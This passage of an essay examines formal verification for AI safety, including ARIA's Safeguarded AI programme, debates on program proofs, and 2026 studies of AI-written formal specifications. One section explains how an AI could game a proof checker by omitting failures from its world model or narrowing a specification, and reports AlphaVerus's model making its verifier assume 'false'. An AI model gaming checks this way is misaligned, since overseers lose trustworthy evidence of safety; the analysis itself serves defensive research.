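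The true risk may be lower than the bound, since a world outside M need not lead to harm. If it led to harm only one time in ten, the second term would shrink to 0.1% and the total to about 2.1%. But someone would have to justify the "one in ten" as well as the 1% and the 2%, because the proof provides none of these numbers. They have to come from tests, experience and expert judgement, even though Dalrymple and colleagues turned to proofs because they consider tests alone inadequate for dangerous systems.

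M must also describe the AI system, including its hardware. A proof about last month's version of the controller does not cover the one now running. A mistake in the checker or its logic would add another term to the bound, though running several kernels keeps that term small.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of the second term. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet the specification in reality. With an ε of one in ten thousand, confidence falls to about 90% after 1,000 steps. A grid controller that acts once a second takes 31.5 million steps a year, so keeping the doubt about its model below 1% for that year would require an ε of about one in three billion. They suggest approving systems for limited periods, which makes n smaller. Their formula does not account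 for harm that the specification omits.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple was able to test these ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first.

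In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme and moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that aim depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had disproved that hypothesis.

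Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software and models, and it no longer relies on a rule that powerful AI may act only with a proof.

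The first major application is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, offers to fund three to six "blue teams" that build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks building and proving, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the result, and the blue teams then have a week to review its report and choose a new target. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, gives 31 October 2026 as a cut-off for further proposals. ARIA has promised to announce the successful first-round applicants "in the coming months".

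Software suits this approach because its world model is relatively small. An attacker who can only send data over a network has a limited set of actions, and a model can in principle describe them all. The main obstacle until now has been labour. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, and AI can do much of this work.

ARIA says in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a compact kernel can check any proof. This is true of the proofs, but ARIA also warns that the specification may be incomplete, the attacker model may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use. It has set aside £2–3 million for the red team because no proof can rule these problems out.

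ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other manipulation of people or tampering with suppliers. Perfect proofs that software meets its specification could therefore leave most of the cost in place. For example, a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a system that lets the thief in still meets the login requirement that Tegmark and Omohundro call easy to write.

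### When the AI writes the model and the specification

A proof checker remains useful as AI improves because the rule for modus ponens is the same whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the step. Developers fixed the kernel bugs of 2026 without changing that rule. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

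For an aircraft controller, engineers can write the world model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or fragile ecosystems. There, an AI would have to write the model or learn it from data. Language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes what could happen and how likely each outcome is. They also suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different results. To replace old software with verified code, an AI would work out from the old code what the software was supposed to do.

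An AI's help in writing the world model M and the specification S could be valuable, since it may notice a danger that people overlooked. Critics doubt that anyone can model open settings accurately enough, but even if an AI could, people would still need to trust it. The checker takes M and S as given, so it does not test whether what an AI writes in them is correct. People can review both, as long as they can still understand them.

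The AI may simply make a mistake. If it writes the model of the grid without knowing that a certain type of transformer fails in extreme heat, the proof can be valid and the grid can still fail in a heatwave.

The AI's aims can also influence the world model M and the specification S that it writes. An AI rewarded in training for getting its plans approved cannot get a false proof past a sound checker, but it can leave out of M the one failure that would get its plan rejected, or define "outage" in S so narrowly that the plan never causes one. Both changes also make the proof easier, because each possibility missing from M is one less case to cover. An AI under pressure to deliver proofs therefore has a reason to write weak models and specifications even if it has no hostile intent.

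In the extreme case, M contradicts itself and no possible world fits it. Every claim then holds "in every model in M", including the claim that the system is safe. The language model in AlphaVerus exploited the same loophole when it learned to make its verifier assume "false". A program can look for contradictions, but a world model can be consistent and still omit a fact that would undermine the safety claim.

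Even if people write M and S themselves, a more capable AI can make the old estimates of m and h too low. Suppose 1,000 plans for running the grid meet the specification, but 20 of them cause harm that it does not mention. A plan picked at random has a 2% chance of being harmful. But if the harmful plans are also the cheapest, perhaps because cutting off a district saves money, an AI that can reliably find the cheapest plan will choose a harmful one every time. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem under the name of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it constrains is a strong planner.

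Dalrymple and colleagues plan to keep the AI that writes proofs harmless by letting it interact only with a theorem prover and training it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it has almost no information about the outside world. An AI that writes world models can't be restricted this way, because it needs information about power lines, weather and people to do its job. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI still depend on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". One of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

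## What must a question be like before a small checker can settle it?

A proof checker lets people accept a proof without knowing whether its author was honest, competent or even human. It can do this because of the kind of question it answers. No known program does the same for a world model or specification from an AI system, so whoever receives one needs to know whether the system is honest and competent, or else has to review the text in detail.

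### Five conditions

The question "Is this a valid proof of that statement?" meets five conditions:

1. Written rules determine the right answer.
2. The submitted object contains all the evidence, so the checker never has to ask anyone or measure anything.
3. Each step is cheap to check on its own, using only that step and the few earlier ones it cites.
4. Acceptance means the same whoever submitted the object.
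5. One set of rules serves every proof in a given logic, whether the theorem concerns prime numbers or a processor.

Miller's *Communicating and trusting proofs* describes a market that such a checker could support. A company that needs a proof about a safety-critical system publishes the statement and pays anyone whose proof passes the company's own checker. Sellers can use any software, however buggy. The company only has to make sure that the theorem it advertises is the one it needs. It could not advertise for "an accurate model of our power grid" in this way, because it would have no program that could check whether a submitted model was accurate.

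Real proof files are less self-contained than the list suggests. The mathematician Andrej Bauer points out in Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* that files in Rocq and Agda, another proof assistant, leave out large stretches of reasoning about equality, which the checker reconstructs while checking. In the comments, Günter Rote argues that every system should be able to print a proof so explicit that a simple program can check it in time proportional to its length. He mentions that the low-level version of the Kepler proof came to only about 100 megabytes compressed. Either practice meets the condition about evidence, since the checker can reconstruct whatever is missing using only the file and the rules.

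A small checker can settle a question only if the evidence is convincing even when the sender is dishonest. Suppose someone claims that two formulas always give the same value, and offers as evidence that they agreed on randomly chosen numbers. If the formulas are x² and x, almost any number will show that they differ, but 0 and 1 won't, and a dishonest sender can claim to have picked those at random. Pollack (1997) makes this point in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* about proofs that depend on coin tosses. Readers who toss the coins themselves have reason to believe the result, but a written record of the tosses isn't enough because the sender may have faked them. Test results for a world model have the same weakness if the model's author chose the tests.

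The table applies the conditions to four questions.

| Condition | Is this a valid proof? | Is this formula unsatisfiable? | Does this specification capture the intent? | Is this world model accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules determine the answer | Yes | Yes | No; people have not written down everything they want | No; the answer depends on the world |
| The submission contains all the evidence | Yes | Only if a certificate comes with the answer | No; some of it is in people's heads | No; someone has to make observations |
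| Each step is cheap to check on its own | Yes, apart from some long computations | Yes, though there may be millions of steps | No; a missing requirement is not in any line | No; a missing cause of failure is not in any line |
| Acceptance means the same from any sender | Yes | Yes | No; it depends on whether the author understood and shared the aim | No; a sender can pick favourable data |
| One set of rules serves all cases | Yes, within a logic | Yes | No; each client wants something different | No; a grid and a virus need different evidence |

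A question that fails a condition can sometimes meet it once the sender supplies more information, as with unsatisfiability. If a solver answers only "no", the checker has to do the whole search itself, but a certificate reduces the job to a series of lookups. This works because the rules of logic already determine whether a formula is unsatisfiable, and only the evidence was missing. There are no such rules for intent and accuracy, so a cleverer kind of certificate could not do the same for them.

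Omissions are the hardest errors to check for in a world model. When a proof lacks a necessary step, a later step cites something that isn't there, and the checker stops. But if a grid model leaves out a way for transformers to fail, every remaining line can still be correct, and nothing in the file shows that anything is missing.

### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

Pollack imagines someone handing over computer files and saying they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the problem of believing them into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a correct derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can check. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formula at the end really means Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack argues that no machine can answer this, because readers have to compare the formula with their own informal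 understanding of the theorem.

He considers this manageable in mathematics. The reader needs to study only the formula, the definitions behind it, and any assumptions the proof still depends on, not the thousands of lemmas in between. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is not much different from the informal one, so the job is about as hard as for an ordinary journal article.

Pollack thinks mathematicians might eventually stop wondering whether a string of symbols is "really" the conjecture. If they come to work formally from the start, with definitions that everyone accepts, they will state new conjectures in formal terms. The Riemann proof came close to this, since its statement was in Lean's main library before the proof existed.

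A theorem about the safety of a power grid is much harder to read, because its statement includes the world model and the specification, and a reader has to read all of both to know what was proved. The people who depend on the grid also don't start with a formal statement of what they want, so somebody has to translate their wishes into one for each new system.

### Programs, models and the world

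On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland appeared to show a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. It was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The officials assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had worked from a model of the sky in which only missiles would produce that kind of signal, and they would have written the specification from the same model. The program could have met that specification and still raised the alarm when the moon rose.

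Smith distinguishes the program, the model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, and program verification grew out of it. In 1985 there was no comparable theory of how a model relates to the world, and Smith was unsure whether that relation could be treated formally. The problem mostly doesn't arise in mathematics, because mathematics studies models and abstract structures.

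Smith argues that what computer scientists call a proof of correctness is a proof that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted them to call it "relative consistency" instead. In his example, a program that must split a number into two factors is given 14 and returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. He also points out that a simulation tests the program against the model, so it cannot reveal that the model omits something real, such as the moon.

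Smith still valued such proofs, because trying to write one forces people to spell out their model, which often reveals mistakes. He also thought size was a serious limit. Verification could then handle programs of a few hundred lines, while the planned "Star Wars" missile defence would have needed at least ten million. That limit has since risen a lot, first with seL4 and now with AI systems that write the proofs. The gap between model and world has not narrowed in the same way, because a longer proof only covers more of the model.

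### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping argument. His *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. People can prove things about algorithms, but they can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility".

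Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) responded with *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter with ten signatures that called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, arguing that researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Charlie Martin, one of Fetzer's critics in an online newsgroup, supported this point in the thread *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990) by quoting two books, from 1982 and 1985, that warned readers about faulty hardware. One of the books also warned about specifications that fail to describe the expected behaviour.

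People did hold the view Fetzer attacked, though. He was answering the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. Martin himself reports that Hoare thought testing unnecessary once a program had a proof, and calls this folly. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft defending the field, says its goal is to eliminate tests on individual cases.

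By February 1990 the two sides nearly agreed. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer wrote that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and that they should be one method among several. Martin replied that he agreed with almost all of it. Another participant, Ralph Johnson, still objected to the word "inconclusive", because a proof does let a programmer conclude that the code contains no silly mistakes.

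Some later critics answer Fetzer more briefly. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, observes that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, so verifying real programs is certainly possible. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but the specification it uses rules nothing out. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against people who would give up testing altogether. When he asked one of the developers of seL4 what they still test in a fully verified kernel, the answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is the one people intended.

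The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agrees that a theorem concerns a mathematical model and that nobody can prove the model fits, but this is true of all applied mathematics, which engineers still use to build bridges. The quality of the evidence for a particular model is what matters. Models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines and know how they work. Models of a system's surroundings and users are far worse, and Barwise thinks many supposed program bugs are really mismatches between the two.

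In McCarthy's airport example, a program that controls landings might have to clear a plane to land only after its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question, but whether the planes land safely also depends on working sensors, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. McCarthy suggests writing down both requirements and proving that the first implies the second under a stated theory of pilots and planes. The airport's operators could then see which assumptions they were relying on, though the proof would not make those assumptions true.

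### Is the difference only one of degree?

A proof checker is a program running on a physical computer, so Fetzer's argument applies to it too. Anyone who trusts its verdict is relying on a model of that computer. Pollack had hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises no new philosophical problem, but concluded that it does, because the belief depends on physics. He adds that verifying the whole computer wouldn't help, because the proof would be too long to read and would itself need a trusted checker.

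People also have to assume without proof that the logic is consistent, and judge that its rules match what they mean by valid reasoning. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis open *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness is the same as a vague intuitive feeling for it. Barwise notes that logicians needed many attempts to get the rules for "all" and "some" right, and that many published versions were wrong. So a kernel contains, in a sense, both a world model and a specification. Someone who accepts these because of expert judgement and long experience, but refuses to accept an expert's model of a grid on the same grounds, seems to be applying a double standard.

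No sharp line separates assumptions that deserve trust from those that don't. But a proof checker leaves only a small set of assumptions unproved. That set stays the same for decades, and every proof the checker accepts relies on it.

A checker's size matters because people have to read its code before they can trust it. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the theorem prover NQTHM, that for years the program's code was longer than all the proofs it had ever checked. A sceptic would have had less to read by checking the proofs directly. This problem would be worse for a program that could judge the accuracy of any world model, because it would need to contain at least as much knowledge of the world as the models it judged.

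Sharing matters because it spreads the work of scrutiny across projects. If experts spend 10,000 hours examining a kernel and its logic, and 10,000 projects then rely on both, that comes to one hour per project. Giving the same scrutiny to a separate world model for each project would take 100 million hours, and a model of a power grid would need more work as the operator added lines and customers installed solar panels. McCarthy makes a similar point about the worry that each verifier needs another verifier to check it. A widely used verifier is a single program, so it is practical to put a great deal of work into it.

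A bug in a shared kernel puts every proof that relies on it at risk, but one repair fixes the checker for everybody. By contrast, adding a missing type of fault to one grid's model doesn't improve a hospital's model.

Some world models share these advantages to an extent. Every program for a given processor can use the same description of its instructions, and engineers can compare that description with millions of identical chips. Getting the description right still takes care. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes work on Viper, a deliberately simple microprocessor for safety-critical uses such as nuclear power plants. She and her colleagues found errors in two of the formal descriptions of Viper, though the chips appeared to be free of them. A correct proof about such a description could therefore have applied to a slightly different processor from the one on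 sale.

### Three claims about checking

The debate since 1985 mixes up three claims, and people who accept one often assume that it settles the others.

No program can check a specification against everything people intend, or a model against the whole world, because, as Cohn explains, logic applies to descriptions, and neither a chip nor an intention is a description. Giving the program a year of measurements doesn't change this, since the measurements are also a description, taken by certain sensors at certain times. Human reviewers have the same limitation because, as Smith says, they also reason from partial models.

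A program can check a model against some data, or a specification against a second formal text. In a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog about the history of computing, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson warned that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Such a check can still be very useful if the two models have different origins. While translating a diagram of Viper into logic, Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the mistake much later, by an unsystematic inspection. If a colleague had translated the same diagram separately, the two versions would probably have differed on those lines, and a program could have reported where. McCarthy likewise recommends redundant specifications to catch requirements that don't match what the customer wanted.

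Whether such checks can be small depends on the model. Suppose a model of the grid allows the frequency to change by at most 0.1 hertz per second, and a log shows 50.00, 49.95 and 49.80 hertz in successive seconds. A program of a few lines can detect that the second drop, 0.15 hertz, exceeds the limit, which means that either the model rules out something that happened or the sensor was faulty.

Now suppose the permitted change depends on the output of rooftop solar panels, which nobody measured. To reject the model, the program has to show that no possible solar output explains the log, which may require a long search. The modeler can make this search unnecessary by submitting a solar figure for every second, much as a SAT solver supplies hints. The program then only has to check that each reading is within the limit for that second's figure. It will accept the model if the figures fit,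 even if the panels' actual output that day was quite different.

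## Can anything check that a specification says what was meant?

Intent is clearest in mathematics, where a famous theorem has had the same meaning for decades and many people can recognise a wrong version of it. If people write incorrect formal statements even in mathematics, specifications for power grids and AI systems will be harder to get right.

### Statements that are true but not what people meant

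A mistake that makes a statement false is usually discovered. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it without exploiting a kernel bug, and anyone who tries will probably find out why.

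A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one can be proved, so it gives no such warning. *Discover and Prove* (2026), a paper on AI provers for competition mathematics, lists three ways existing formal versions of problems differ from the originals. Some contain the answer contestants have to find, some require only part of the proof, and some add assumptions contestants don't have. Each difference makes the problem easier, and a proof checker will accept a proof of the easier problem.

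Some of the mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 have a more basic mismatch. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) complains that people assumed the Lean statements matched the papers and so treated the problems as solved on the day of release.

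A reader can find such a mismatch by comparing the two statements. This is quick if the formal one is short and uses definitions from Mathlib, which experts have reviewed. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports that its writer has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

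According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. If the definitions had left a finite simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. But a proof would not reveal a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because every finite simple group would still be on it.

### A proof that no program can resolve every ambiguity

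Mathematical writing leaves many things for the reader to fill in. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no program can fill them in correctly in every case. In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial p and defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

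Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution, so there is no least n without a solution, and neither N nor r exists. A faithful translator would have refused to translate the passage, but Bastounis and colleagues give a natural-looking Lean translation that Lean accepts. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the translation silently sets N to 0 and r to 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 4.

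It can be extremely hard to determine whether N exists. For a single n, a program has to show that none of the infinitely many combinations of x₁ to xₖ solves the equation, and no program can do this for all polynomials. It then has to find out whether this holds for any of the infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for nine or more unknowns, no program can always decide whether N exists, even if it could look up whether any given program ever stops. They can make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem on a standard scale of difficulty.

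This worst-case theorem rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but not one that handles most texts correctly and flags those it can't settle. Bastounis and colleagues say a trustworthy translator would have to flag many texts. A single text may be easy to settle, as the polynomial above was.

Proof checkers get around a similar result, the undecidability of provability, because the author supplies the proof. The textbook author could likewise supply a proof that N exists, and a careful translation would require that proof before using N. This would not help when nobody can find such a proof, but a human reader could not resolve those cases either.

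The theorem also concerns only gaps in which a definite but hard mathematical fact decides whether the text makes sense. When an engineer asks for a grid to "stay stable", no mathematical fact determines which disturbances they had in mind.

Bastounis and colleagues then discuss a real case, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper in English and a Lean version. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a different bound on a pressure term. Both differences are in intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem, but they object to treating the code as confirmation of the paper's own argument.

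In a simpler experiment, a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which establishes the theorem but does not support the user's argument.

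A better proof is welcome if all that matters is whether a controller meets its specification. But a regulator who reads a plain-English explanation of why the controller is safe should not assume that the formal proof confirms that explanation.

### How often AI translations change the meaning

In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations (definitions and theorems) that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations' faithfulness mainly with other AI systems.

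In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by asking eight AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original's meaning. To test this rule, three people graded a random sample of outputs from another system, and the rule matched their majority verdict in 54 of 59 cases.

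The best of the eight systems was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the rule. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority found real errors in 54 of them. According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts who see both texts can disagree about whether they match.

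With access to Lean's error messages, the agent produced more correct translations, but also many more wrong ones that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed the judges and 9 failed. With the error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 passed and 76 failed. The agent could repair a rejected statement until Lean accepted it, and the repair sometimes changed the meaning. An AI that writes specifications with feedback only from a verifier can change their meaning in the same way.

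Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each working without tools, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 itself. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems review the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge rejected, and the systems found translation errors in only four. In earlier tests, this review had missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the models' full error rate is unknown, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the judge now seems to make more mistakes than the translator on textbook mathematics.

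The judge's warnings become less useful as bad translations become rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them, accepts the tenth, and rejects 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors. Someone who has to read 108 rejected specifications to find nine bad ones may stop reading carefully.

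Most such measurements also leave out definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, notes that earlier work on faithfulness covered easier material and did not test whether definitions matched. Yet nearly all the text behind the formal Hodge conjecture is definitions.

### Proving expected consequences

A program that checks a specification needs something to compare it with, which a person or an AI has to supply. This could be a consequence that should follow from the specification. If a prover can derive that consequence, the specification is at least strong enough to guarantee it.

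*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function should return the elements that two lists have in common. The AI-written specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. It left out the requirement that every shared element appear in the result, so an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but an automated test found the gap.

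Trying to prove a simple consequence, such as that the common elements of [1, 2] and [2, 3] are [2], would have exposed the same gap. When a Dafny program calls a function, the verifier uses only the function's specification, not its code. It cannot prove that the answer is [2] because the specification also allows an empty list. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports such tests on 110 Dafny programs with specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The tests exposed all the specification defects in the study, including some in programs that the verifier had accepted. A few were found only after the researchers added statements that the verifier should reject.

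The simplest version of this check looks for empty specifications and needs nothing from the user. A specification is empty if no input meets its requirements for inputs, or if every output meets its requirements for outputs. In either case, any program satisfies it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*VerusEval*, 2026) looked for both faults in 7,081 AI-written specifications for Rust programs. The verifier, Verus, had already accepted a proof that each program met its specification. Verus proved that 104 of the specifications were empty. Such a proof is conclusive, but few bad specifications are empty.

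An engineer could try to prove that the hospital never loses power under the grid controller whose specification mentions only frequency. The attempt would fail because the specification lets the controller cut off the hospital's district. The engineer has to think of the hospital first, but naming a few outcomes that must never happen is often easier than writing a complete set of requirements.

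### Running examples

A specification can also be compared with individual cases whose right answers are already known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that should find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number isn't there. A specification can fail in four ways, and each needs its own kind of example:

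- It may reject a valid input. If it requires each number to be larger than the one before, it rejects the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.
- It may accept an invalid input, such as the unsorted list 3, 2, 3.
- It may reject a correct output, such as −1 when the program looks for 24 in the first list.
- It may accept a wrong output. If it only requires the number at the returned position to be 20, it accepts position 3, although the first 20 is at position 1.

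Verus specifications are logical formulas, and Verus normally cannot run them on an example. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to turn most of them into ordinary programs that accept or reject a given case. They then asked AI agents to write specifications, rather than solutions, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each problem had more than 200 test cases on average, many of them from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. An agent solved a problem only if its specification correctly accepted or rejected every case.

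The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.1%. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task is than of what AI can do now. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% without the cases that a specification should reject, so many of its specifications allowed everything they should but also some things they shouldn't. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because a verifier can then approve a harmful program.

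Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, so it could usually solve a problem that it had failed to describe formally. When the same model judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of 191 that the test cases had shown to be wrong.

Passing the examples is only limited evidence that a specification is correct. Wang and colleagues tested the same 7,081 specifications against examples and found that 23.6% were wrong. Of the specifications that passed every available example, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference specification for the same programming task.

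To see what the examples missed, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to the reference. The examples caught 771, or 81.8%. One change they missed was the deletion of the requirement that a number N be greater than 0. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, so the changed specification still rejected them all.

The examples caught none of the 72 changes that made the demands on the output stricter. The correct answers in the tests all came from one reference program, and the stricter specifications still allowed everything that program did. Those specifications might have ruled out other correct programs, but the tests contained none of those programs' answers.

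Codeforces has an official judge for every problem and thousands of contestants who try to break each other's solutions. A grid operator has records of past faults, but no authoritative list of how a new controller should respond to faults that haven't happened yet.

### Comparing two specifications

Two people can each write a specification from the same request, and a prover can then try to show that the two are equivalent. Unlike a set of examples, such a proof covers every possible input.

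Wang and colleagues split the comparison into four proofs, so that a failure shows the researcher where to look. Two check that each specification accepts every input the other accepts, and two do the same for outputs. In one of their examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allows [9]. Three proofs succeed, but Verus cannot prove that the reference allows every output that the AI's specification allows.

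Only 42.3% of the 7,081 specifications passed all three checks: for emptiness, on the examples and against the reference. The models that wrote them, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were old by then, so current models might do considerably better. The comparison with the reference flagged 3,765 specifications, far more than the other two checks. A flag does not prove an error, because Verus sometimes fails to find a proof that exists, and the specification and the reference may differ only on inputs that neither accepts. More than half of the flags had no other evidence to support them.

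The reference can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 references as suspicious and, on review, judged 36 of them probably defective. One lacked a guarantee it should have had, and 11 AI-written specifications had failed the equivalence check against it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference. In 17 other cases, an empty specification was equivalent to the reference, so the reference was empty too. Checking equivalence therefore helps only if the two specifications' authors do not make the same mistake.

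For theorems, the comparison needs an extra precaution. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" mean different things, but both are true, so each logically implies the other. A prover can show that the first implies the second by proving the second and ignoring the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required each proof to use the statement it started from. They certified 113 of 183 pairs of formal statements as equivalent this way and found no proof for the other 70. Program specifications have less of this problem because they describe which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, so two equivalent specifications must agree on every case.

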